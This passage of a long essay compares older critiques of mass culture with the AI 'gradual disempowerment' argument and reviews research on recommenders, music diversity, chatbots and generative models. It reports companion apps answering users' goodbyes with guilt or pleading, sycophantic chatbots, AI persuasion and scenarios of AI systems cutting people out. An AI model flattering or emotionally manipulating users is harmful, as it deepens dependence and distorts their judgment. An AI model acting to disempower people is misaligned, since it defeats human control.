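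Asking people afterward worked for posts A and B, but it may not work for chatbots that flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got agreeable answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The flattering chatbot therefore does better on both clicks and endorsement, and only a standard based on how people's lives go, including their relationships, would count against it.

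In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can stay on a platform longer than their reflective selves want. Companion apps are an almost pure case, because a user who types "goodbye" has said that they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the apps answered roughly 40 percent of them with guilt, pleading or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

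The effects of months of chatbot use are less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialized less by the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

Generated video is at an earlier stage. Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated videos in September 2025, and OpenAI said it was not optimizing its feed for time spent. In both feeds, people wrote the prompts and software ranked the results, so human makers still had to learn which videos ranked well. A feed that generated each video from the viewer's reaction to the last one would not need those makers.

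Chatbots could be less of a problem than social media for two reasons. A student who stops talking to a companion app misses no gossip, so the pressure to stay that Bursztyn and colleagues measured should be weaker. Many chatbots are also sold by subscription, which rewards a company for renewals more than for long sessions. This second protection is already weakening, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

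### Does the advertising work?

Tim Hwang, who once worked on AI policy at Google, thinks critics who describe targeted advertising as mind control make the same mistake as advertising companies, which is to overstate how well it works. In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), he compares online advertising to the mortgage market before 2008. Buyers can't easily inspect what they are paying for, many advertisements go unseen, and bots account for some of the clicks.

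He has good evidence. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that when eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, nearly everyone who would have clicked on them clicked on the free link below instead. Advertisements on other searches won some new customers but lost money on average. Similarly, Stray and colleagues list removing political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram among the changes that had no effect on attitudes.

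This most weakens Zuboff's account, which depends on companies being able to steer behavior reliably. It hardly affects Smythe's, because he denied that the media had any "black box" of psychological manipulation and his argument depends only on advertisers being willing to pay for audiences, as they still are. Meta's advertising revenue rose from about $84 billion in 2020 to more than $160 billion in 2024. That doesn't prove that the advertisements work, but it does mean that the crash Hwang feared hadn't come. Holding people's attention is also different from changing what they buy, and Meta's 2020 tests show that ranking does hold attention.

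The weak results for banners and search links may not apply to chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. A conversation with an AI changed political opinions between 41 and 52 percent more than reading a short message written by one, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The effect may be smaller outside the study, where people aren't paid to have the conversation and most can close the window when a chatbot starts selling them something. But the participants were discussing politics with an unfamiliar chatbot, and someone who has confided in the same one every night for a year may be easier to persuade.

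## Where the four accounts predict different things

If chatbots sell things better than banner ads do, that strengthens the attention critics' argument but doesn't change it. Several readers of Kulveit and colleagues think the same is true of the whole argument about AI and culture, and that AI only speeds up what critics had already described.

### The charge that AI adds only speed

The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Nobody decided that English would lose most of its case endings, or that men would stop wearing hats. He also sees no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and he expects ownership of AI to stay fairly spread out because people already copy models such as DeepSeek very cheaply.

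Robin Hanson, also an economist, has a theory of how culture goes wrong without AI. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can steer fast enough for the bends. Hanson thinks competition among many different ways of life steers a culture. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon replaced any that drifted off course. Since then those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite culture. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and cultures rarely die. Hanson concludes that shared norms may have been drifting in harmful directions for more than a century, and his leading example is falling fertility. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most issues people have with AI are "issues they have with the future, even without AI".

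Others attribute the harms in the AI account to capitalism. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang as saying that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". They imagine an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time with each patient, or let managers give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four other doctors. Which happens depends on market incentives. The same reasoning applies to culture, because producers already copy works that sell and drop those that don't.

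The charge is that people never steered culture, that it was drifting before AI arrived, and that profit already decided much of what spread. Each part is at least partly true.

Cowen's question is the easiest to answer, because the argument about human hosts requires only that culture depend on people, not that people control it. Nobody controls English, for example, but it has to stay learnable because each generation of children must learn it. People could lose the protection this dependence gives them even if they never controlled their culture.

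Hanson's account is harder to answer because the drift he describes could look the same as drift caused by AI. But if he is right, norms should go wrong wherever cultural variety is low and failing cultures survive, even where people use little AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, some of the damage should follow the spread of AI. Studying the Amish can't settle this, because they keep both the elite culture and AI at a distance. Researchers would need to compare places that share the elite culture but differ in how much AI they use. They could start now, though such places also differ in wealth and schooling.

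Hanson also draws a very different conclusion about AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that market competition among AIs will be strong enough to end the drift, as long as people neither shield AIs from the market nor force them to follow human culture. A commenter asks why anyone would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. This is the weak point in Hanson's view, because a culture can be very good at lasting without doing people any good, which is what Kulveit fears.

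Kulveit answers the general charge by saying that readers mistake the argument for a story they already know. In the discussion under *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, for example, one commenter describes AIs that compete so hard for resources that they can't spare any to support people, or that keep a few people in zoos. Another replies that this is the takeover AI safety researchers have always worried about, and would reserve "gradual disempowerment" for a future in which nobody violently overthrows the Belgian government and elections go on every four years.

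Kulveit suspects that people find misaligned culture hard to think about because culture is part of who they are. That might explain why they resist the idea, but they could resist a false idea for the same reason. A better response to their doubts would be a prediction that the familiar accounts don't make.

### Changing one thing at a time

The four accounts attribute the harm to different causes, so they imply different remedies. The example here is an app that offers AI-generated videos and a chatbot and leaves its users worse off. For each account, the table shows whether a single change would fix the problem if everything else stayed the same.

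| Change | Culture industry | Form of the medium | Attention economy | AI replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public or nonprofit owner | Yes, if it no longer has to sell | No | Only if it stops selling attention | No |
| A different form, such as printed articles | No | Yes | No | No |
| Optimizing for what people endorse on reflection | Hardly, since the industry formed their taste | No | Yes | Partly, while people's judgments still count |
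| People doing most of the making, choosing and conversing | No | No | No | Yes |

The first "yes" is conditional because Adorno and Horkheimer did not think every new owner would make a difference. They thought culture was alike everywhere, and remarked that the showy office buildings of authoritarian countries looked much like those elsewhere. On their account, a ministry that ran the app the way a studio would run it would change little.

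Postman expected even less from a change of owner. In *The Age of Show Business*, a chapter of *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, he writes that television attacks literate culture instead of extending it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Teaching children how to see TV* reports his view that *Sesame Street* and *The Electric Company* "pretend to be an ally of education" while tying children to the screen. He preferred David Letterman's talk show, whose odd camera tricks made television seem strange. By that standard, a chatbot that kept reminding people how it worked might help them more than one with a kinder owner.

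Researchers can already begin to test the effect of ownership. Schneier and Sanders describe Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers, using data licensed for AI training. They argue that commercial chatbots flatter people because developers choose to train them to please, but a commenter on their essay calls the flattery "inherent in the design". Researchers could put the same questions to Apertus and to a commercial model of similar ability, through identical chat windows. If both flattered equally, a profit-seeking owner would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could then train two copies of one model, only one of them on users' ratings. If the copy trained without ratings flattered much less, the cause would be the ratings rather than the chat window.

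The last row of the table matters most for the question of novelty. People did all the creative work at Warner Brothers in 1944 and at ABC in 1983, and the older critics still objected. Their critiques therefore give no reason to expect the app to improve just because people replace its AI systems. To test this, a company could run two versions of the app with the same owner, format and ranking rule, one with people doing the work and the other with AI systems. Researchers could already run a cheaper experiment that passes stories along chains of people, chains of AI models and mixed chains, and compares which stories survive. It would show what models tend to preserve, but not whether a society that relied on them could still correct its mistakes.

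Real reforms seldom change only one thing. A public broadcaster that drops advertising changes both its owner and what it has reason to measure, so if its programs improve, the result fits both Adorno's account and Smythe's. A failed reform can also mislead. If advertising and the replacement of people are each enough to ruin the app, removing only one would leave it just as bad, and a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither does harm. Some experiments therefore have to change two things together.

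### Predictions that all four share

All four accounts predict that people will find it harder to stop consuming culture and that works will become more alike, but they differ on why works will converge. Adorno and Horkheimer expected sameness because studios repeat what has sold. Postman expected it because television turns every subject into entertainment. The attention critics expect creators to copy whatever draws a large audience. Sahoo expects AI to favor the groups that dominate its training data.

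Finding more sameness therefore can't show that the AI version is new. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in four chance that replacing people is a separate cause, and that otherwise the older causes explain everything. If songs become more alike, and this was 80 percent likely in either case, the chance is still one in four. Now suppose a style persists although hardly anyone wants it. Say this was 30 percent likely if replacement is a separate cause and 2 percent likely if it isn't. The chance then rises to

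0.25 × 0.3 / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

These figures are invented, but they show why one strange case could matter more than a thousand similar songs.

Sahoo's proposed index mixes the two kinds of evidence. It combines three measures of human involvement with a measure of how diverse AI-made and AI-ranked works are, compared with what people in the same place produced before. If the four parts have equal weight, the index falls by 0.1 whether diversity drops from 0.8 to 0.4 or the measure of human conversation drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but only the drop in conversation is specific to the AI account. Sahoo also proposes that companies report their contribution to each part every quarter, and those separate figures would be more useful here than the total.

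In all four accounts, people may also not notice what they are losing. Kulveit writes that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why it is good. Postman earlier made a similar point about Huxley's contented citizens, as did Adorno and Horkheimer about satisfied moviegoers. This makes all four accounts harder to disprove, since a critic who treats complaints as evidence of harm can also treat contentment as a sign that the harm is deeper.

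*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that new technologies have often met. If people saw the harm, organized against it and changed how companies used AI, that would count against the claim that the loss keeps people from noticing it, whatever caused the loss.

### Limits, winners and audiences

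The accounts differ on how harmful a lasting piece of culture can be. Studios and platforms need customers who stay alive, have some money and come back, so the causes the older critics describe limit the harm, even if only loosely. AI systems that carry culture themselves could remove this limit. Hanson thinks wealth and peace have already weakened it, so a belief that keeps spreading while its followers lose their health or savings would not be enough to support the AI account. The belief would also have to fade when AI systems stopped repeating it.

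Researchers could check the first part today by following groups that have formed around chatbots and recording what members give up. Checking the second part would take years, and a company would have to change its model and let researchers watch what happened. One commenter on Kulveit's post doubts that such losses would be a special kind of crisis, because people already use their resources badly by their own standards. That is a fair point about how much the harm matters, but it doesn't settle whether the limit still holds.

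The accounts also disagree about who gains. For Adorno and Horkheimer, it is the studio owners, and for the attention critics, it is the platforms that sell attention. Postman thought every technology had winners, though he didn't think they directed its course. Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which no human group keeps its influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials. But he sees little argument that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what their developers intended. He asks why the dozens of people in charge would "submit to such extreme cultural drift".

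Kulveit's best answer is that power doesn't protect people whose preferences have changed. He writes that if the Xhosa had voted, "they would have voted to kill the cattle". The owners of an AI company live in the same culture as their customers, so it may change what they want too.

The deciding case would be a group of owners who tried to stop their systems from spreading a belief, had the money and legal power to do so, and failed. Current profits can't decide between the accounts, since all four allow owners to do well at first. Researchers could watch for smaller versions of this failure now, such as a company that repeatedly tries and fails to remove a behavior from its chatbots. But a behavior that persists after a few months of work may only be a hard engineering problem. And if the owners no longer wanted to stop the belief, there would be no failed attempt to observe.

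The accounts disagree most clearly about whether culture can grow without a human audience. The older critics all took that audience for granted, and only the AI account predicts that AI systems will make, select and build on works that people ignore.

Apparent examples of culture without a human audience often turn out to have one. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit presents this as an early sign of AI systems becoming a new kind of host for culture. But people wrote both the joke and the article, and the recipe spread partly because people found it funny.

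Researchers could run a cleaner test in a laboratory today by giving AI agents a shared archive that no person reads, then checking later whether the agents had built on one another's works or only accumulated copies. Outside the laboratory, a good place to look would be agents that a company runs for routine work such as bookkeeping. A turn of phrase or a pointless ritual might spread through the notes these agents leave one another and survive when the company replaces the model. The older accounts give no reason to expect such a habit. It might be harmless, at least until it affected the advice the agents gave to people.

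## Recommendation and the diversity of what people consume

All four accounts expect works to become more alike, and researchers can already check this in music, because recordings go back decades and streaming services log every play. The findings conflict, partly because "diversity" can mean the variety one person hears, the variety a whole population hears, or how much the works differ from one another.

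### Why measures of diversity disagree

A common measure of variety is entropy. If *p* is the share of listening that goes to each genre, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

When four genres are equally common, identifying a song's genre takes two yes-or-no questions, so the entropy is 2 bits. With only one genre, no questions are needed, so the entropy is 0.

Suppose four listeners each divide their time equally among jazz, rock, folk and rap. Later, each listens to only one genre, and each picks a different one. Individual diversity has fallen from 2 bits to 0. But the group still spends a quarter of its time on each genre, so aggregate diversity is still 2 bits.

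The table adds two cases. The third case resembles an example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), where a recommender sends everyone to the same two items. The last column uses the paper's measure of how much listeners differ from one another. It compares each person's mix of genres with the group's average mix and is 0 when everyone has the same mix.

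| What the four people hear | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity | Difference between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four genres equally | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| One genre each, all different | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 |
| Jazz and rock equally | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Only jazz | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

From the first row to the second, aggregate entropy stays the same while the difference between listeners rises. Two researchers studying this change could disagree about whether the population had become more diverse if one measured what the group consumed as a whole and the other measured how much its members differed from one another.

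Economists more often measure how concentrated sales are. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every work sells equally and approaches 1 when one work accounts for nearly all sales. It doesn't depend on how many works or sellers there are, so two record labels with half the market each get the same score as a thousand labels with equal shares. By contrast, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 0.5 for the two labels and 0.001 for the thousand.

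None of these measures accounts for how different the works are from each other. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one listener who alternates between two Beatles songs and another who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Entropy over songs is 1 bit for both. To distinguish the two, Anderson and colleagues place every song in a mathematical space where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together, then measure how widely each person's songs are spread.

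Adorno's claim about hit songs concerns this kind of distance, so testing it requires studying the recordings themselves.

### Fifty years of recorded music

*Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. It described every beat by its notes, tone color and loudness, then compared samples of a million beats from different years. The most common combinations of notes hardly changed in fifty years. But the transitions between them became less varied, the most common tone colors became even more common after 1965, and the typical loudness of a recording rose by 9 decibels.

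The stable vocabulary of notes is weak support for Adorno, because its frequencies follow much the same pattern as word frequencies in written texts. English novels use the same common words decade after decade and still differ from one another. The narrowing of paths and tone colors is better evidence that music became more uniform.

Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of Popular Music*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 30-second clips of 17,094 songs that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010, and sorted them into 13 styles by their chord changes and tone colors. Two of their four measures of diversity fell to a low around 1984, when aggressive drums and loud guitars dominated the charts. Both then recovered as rap spread, and peaked in the early 2000s. Mauch and colleagues tested the theory that a few large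 media companies had steadily reduced variety, and found no evidence for it.

Mauch and colleagues studied only hits and measured how widely they were spread across styles, while Serrà and colleagues pooled the beats of all the songs in a much broader collection. Both could be right about harmony, possibly because of rap. Many rap songs have no identifiable chords, so their arrival added a new kind of song to the charts. It could also have reduced the variety of chord changes in a pool of beats, because those songs contribute so few chord changes.

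Tone color is harder to reconcile, since Serrà and colleagues found that it kept narrowing after 1984. Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, compared hits with random samples from the collection Serrà and colleagues used. They found that hits had become more alike in loudness but were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than fifty years earlier. The hits' similarity in tone color varied from era to era.

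Rising loudness is therefore the best-supported trend toward sameness, and it fits the attention critics' account better than Adorno's. Serrà and colleagues suggest that record companies made recordings louder to catch attention on the radio. Each company only had to worry that its song would sound quieter than the one before, so no agency had to forbid quiet songs.

All three studies begin after Adorno wrote his essay on popular music, so they can't show how alike the songs of 1941 were. They also stop in 2010, before streaming became the main way to listen to music.

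### How people make hits for one another

Even if songs remain varied, people may all choose the same few. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much this depends on seeing what others choose. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

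In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among people who chose independently. The inequality was greater in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

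People can therefore converge on the same songs without a studio making them do so, and even without having an opinion about which songs are good. This makes it harder to infer taste from popularity. Someone who compared two of these worlds might think the people in them liked different music, even though the researchers had assigned people to worlds at random.

The experiment also suggests how a company could create demand. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reports that inverting the songs' popularity rankings made most of the false rankings come true over time. This supports Adorno's argument about promotion, since anyone who controls the download counts can influence what people download. But the songs were all unfamiliar and free to try. A company that faked the popularity of a dull three-hour film would be asking people for a much larger commitment.

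### How recommenders learn from choices they influenced

A recommender learns from how people respond to its own rankings, which creates a feedback loop. A song near the top of the list gets more plays because it is easy to find. Engineers then retrain the recommender on those plays, treating them purely as a measure of what people like, and the song stays near the top.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 users whose tastes never changed. The model multiplies how much a user expects to like each item by *n*^−0.8, where *n* is the item's place on the list, and the user takes the item with the highest result. The record of choices does not show this adjustment for position. An item in tenth place beats the one in first place only if the user expects to like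 it more than 6.3 times as much (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3).

When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, the simulated users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When they retrained the recommenders at every step, the choices kept becoming more alike, beyond what an ideal recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes would have produced, and users didn't enjoy them any more. The users who did worst were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbor's. Real people's tastes can change, though, and a person who grows to love what the recommender suggests may not have lost anything.

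Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, ran a more realistic simulation that started from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retrained them every month for two simulated years, and varied how often people followed the recommendations. In the music data, people who followed them more often had more varied consumption at the end. But individual diversity fell over the two years however often people followed the recommendations.

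Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. However, the rates they tested for how often people follow recommendations included zero, at which the recommender can't narrow anyone's taste. When choosing for themselves, their simulated people picked mostly from what was already popular and what they had consumed before, so some of the narrowing must come from that assumption about human habits.

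The simulation is more informative about how recommenders differ. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of total sales from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everyone did. On the music data, ItemKNN, a simple method that suggests items similar to those a person already has, sent new listeners to obscure artists. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with similar differences between methods. In most countries, ItemKNN favored local music, while a neural network method recommended less of it than people chose for themselves.

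### What happened on Spotify and Netflix

Anderson and colleagues analyzed the listening of more than 100 million Spotify users in July 2019. For the great majority of subscribers, the music they chose themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. Subscribers whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to move away from Spotify's selections. This doesn't prove that recommendations narrow taste, because people may turn to them when they want more of the same. The music classed as Spotify's choice also included playlists made by human editors.

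Among Spotify users who listened equally often, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service and up to 35 points more likely to start paying for it. They may have been more interested in music to begin with. But if variety itself keeps people subscribed, a company that earns its money from subscriptions has a reason to offer it. The attention critics' account of advertising would not lead us to expect this.

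An experiment by Holtz and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. For two weeks in 2019, they showed ten podcasts to each of 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Some saw podcasts chosen to match their taste in music, and the rest saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Personal recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent. Among people who played any podcasts, those with personal recommendations each listened to a less diverse selection, by 11.5 percent, and differed from one another 6 percent more. This is a small shift from the first row of the table toward the second.

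Some of the drop in diversity may reflect how Spotify labeled the shows. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity across only 13 categories, and a single podcast tagged as both comedy and sports counted as diverse listening. The effect was also much weaker elsewhere in the app, where people looked for podcasts themselves. Diversity there was 3.3 percent lower, and the difference between listeners hardly changed.

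An earlier experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the reverse, that individual diversity was the same or higher and aggregate diversity was lower. Holtz and colleagues point out that this experiment used a different algorithm in a different setting and measured sales of individual products, not categories. Results also depend on the comparison group, since a personal selection will look diverse next to a list of bestsellers but may look narrow next to a well-stocked shop.

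*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) instead examines what happens when people start using Spotify. They hear more songs, which makes them more likely to have songs in common by chance. If two people each pick 10 songs at random from 1,000, they will share 0.1 songs on average, but if each picks 100, they will share 10. After adjusting for this, the paper finds that Spotify made people's listening less alike, and that the effect grew over time.

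The largest recent experiment comes from Netflix, where recommendations drive about 80 percent of viewing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied more than 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender, while the other got every improvement Netflix's engineers made during that time. With the improved version, viewing moved away from the most popular 5 percent of titles toward moderately popular ones, but the least popular half of the catalog gained almost nothing.

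Aridor and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much data each title produces. When a recommender has little data on whether a person will like an obscure film, it recommends a hit instead. Better algorithms can find the right audience for a moderately popular film from fewer viewings, but a film that hardly anyone has watched still produces too little data.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index of viewing fell by 1.2 percent, about what a 1.2 percent increase in the number of equally popular titles would produce. The change was small, but it came from only two months of routine improvements. People also watched slightly more and found more titles that they finished, so the added variety didn't reduce engagement. All six researchers worked for Netflix, though. They compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so the experiment can't show what people would watch with no recommender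 or with human editors choosing for them.

*Follow the guides* (2021) compares the listening histories of streaming users with the programs that human editors put together for popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than the users did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists, so which was more diverse depends on the measure.

### Are countries listening to the same music?

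Adorno and Horkheimer expected an industry with worldwide reach to make culture the same everywhere. Bello and Garcia (2021), in *Cultural Divergence in popular music*, tested a similar idea by comparing the Spotify charts of 39 countries from 2017 to mid-2020. Over that period, the charts came to include a wider range of songs, artists and record labels, and countries had fewer hits in common.

Some of this could have happened without anyone's taste changing. People who join Spotify late tend to prefer local music, so a country's chart may become more local as more of its population signs up. Bello and Garcia reduced this problem by leaving out countries where Spotify was still new, and they found a similar trend on iTunes. They couldn't rule out changes that affected both services, such as larger catalogs or more use of recommendations. *The Sound of Diversity*, from the United Nations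 intellectual property agency (WIPO), also describes a turn toward local music in 17 markets between 2013 and 2022, to varying degrees.

A defender of Adorno could reply that a Brazilian hit and a Polish hit may follow the same formula in different languages. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* gives this some support, noting that local producers have widely adopted American trends. But two recent studies of the music itself found national differences. *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* (2025) analyzed recordings that had stayed popular in 62 countries and found that national preferences were distinct and followed cultural boundaries. *Do Melody and Rhythm Coevolve?* (2026) found that melody and rhythm differed between countries more than they would if songs were assigned to countries at random, and that music from countries in the same region was more alike.

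These differences count against the claim that all mass culture is identical. They don't show whether countries are becoming more or less alike, because neither study follows the music over time. Two countries with distinct rhythms today could have had far more distinct ones a century ago.

### Between sameness and fragmentation

The claim that all mass culture is identical poorly describes popular music since 1960. Styles rose and fell, the variety of the American charts recovered after 1984, and national charts moved apart as streaming made foreign music easier to hear. The weaker claim that most songs draw on a small and stable set of conventions still holds. It does not establish Adorno's criticism, because none of these studies tested whether listeners find the songs interchangeable.

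The opposite fear is that personal recommendations will leave people with nothing in common. Holtz and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, but it found only a small shift in podcast categories, far less than listeners having no genres in common. What people stop sharing also matters. If a Finnish teenager and a Chilean one have fewer hits in common, each may have more in common with their neighbors. Neighbors who no longer see any of the same news have lost something more important, and music charts provide no evidence about whether that is happening.

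Sameness and fragmentation can also increase together. If a service gave every user a different list of songs built on the same four chords, entropy over titles would be very high even though the distance between works was very low, a combination Adorno would call pseudo-individualization.

These results also bear on Sahoo's worry about algorithms taking over selection. On Netflix, algorithms already make most of the suggestions that people act on, and improving them made viewing slightly less concentrated. Algorithmic selection therefore doesn't always make consumption more uniform. But people were still involved at every other stage, since they made the films and the recommender learned from what they watched.

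The experiments almost entirely leave out how studios respond to recommenders. Both groups of Netflix subscribers had the same catalog, and 60 days is too short for a studio to start making different films. Aridor and colleagues think that better recommenders will make moderately popular titles more worthwhile to produce, while Chaney and colleagues warn that companies may end up making whatever their algorithms have already promoted. To find out which is right, a streaming service would have to use different recommenders in different countries for several years, and researchers would have to track which films studios paid for in each.

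## What changes when machines make the works

A streaming service that wants a different kind of film has to wait for someone to make it. With a generative model, the company that ranks the works can also produce them. Generative models also automate the one step in making a hit song that Adorno thought was not yet industrialized.

### The last handicraft

Adorno wrote in 1941 that popular music was industrial "only in its promotion and distribution", while the writing of hits was still "in a handicraft stage". A composer, a harmonizer and an arranger might divide the work, but he thought they were only imitating a factory to look modern.

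He also thought the handicraft helped companies hide how standardized their songs were. They had to hide it because listeners who noticed might resist, and songs written by hand still seemed individual. If the handicraft ever disappeared, he wrote, "a synthetic means of hiding standardization would have to be evolved", and he added that the elements of such a means already existed.

AI music generators, which turn a typed description into a finished song, could make the handicraft disappear. In one respect, that would complete Adorno's theory. A generator makes some of its choices at random, so two people who ask for a sad country song get different melodies, even if both songs follow the same scheme. The different melodies hide the sameness, and nobody has to write them.

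Listeners often don't know that they have AI-generated songs in their playlists. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel 2026), 74 percent of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other streaming services in October 2026, 57 percent had at least one AI track in their playlists. One track is not much, and Adorno's argument requires listeners to miss the formula in a song, which they may notice even if they can't tell that a machine made it.

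In another respect, generators are a problem for the theory, because the agencies that Adorno blamed for keeping songs alike don't control what people ask a generator to make. The industry has also mostly declined to promote the results. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reports that Spotify plans to do the same with AI artists. In 1941 an industry promoted songs that people wrote by hand, whereas machines can now produce songs industrially and the largest services hold back promotion. Control over promotion still matters, as Adorno thought, but it can't explain any sameness among songs that nobody promotes.

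### Curation and generation compared

Recommenders and generative models both affect what people see and hear, but they depend on human makers to different degrees.

| | Curation | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system takes in | Finished works, and records of how people responded to them | A large training collection, then a request |
| What limits the supply | How much people make | Computing power and the number of requests |
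| What one more work costs | A maker's time and materials | A small amount of computing |
| Who can refuse to make it | Every maker | The company that runs the model, or the person making the request |

The last row may matter most. Suppose a platform infers from its data that people would listen to songs mocking a singer who has just had a breakdown. A recommender can promote such songs only if someone writes them, and many songwriters would refuse out of decency or concern for their reputation. A generator can produce them if one user asks and the company hasn't blocked the request.

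The songwriters' refusal was never a strong protection, though. If 990 of 1,000 songwriters refuse, a recommender can still send the other ten's songs to millions of people. This supports the view that curation had already taken control away from makers. A songwriter can be free to write anything and still have little influence on culture if nobody hears the songs. Makers also adapt to the ranking, as the Polish party did when it wrote more negative posts for Facebook.

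Sahoo writes that earlier technologies, including recommendation algorithms, "amplified and shaped human cultural participation without replacing it", and that AI is the first that could replace it entirely. He also lists recommendation algorithms among the ways people are already losing control over what spreads. The two claims are compatible if these algorithms took over much of the choosing while people still made all the works. On that view, generative AI removes the platforms' remaining dependence on human makers.

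Whether curation or generation matters more depends on how a work reaches its audience. An AI song on Deezer competes with millions of others, and the company that ranks them can still keep it from being heard, so curation still decides most of what people hear from a catalog. Generation is the new element in conversations with a chatbot. The model writes and delivers its answer in one step, and the user doesn't see what another writer would have said, so the variety of the model's own answers matters much more.

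### Sameness within one model and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested that variety with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They asked more than 70 language models for 50 answers to each request and reported 25 of the models in detail. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

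In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

These numbers look alarming partly because Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

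| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same request, same model | Usually above 0.8 |

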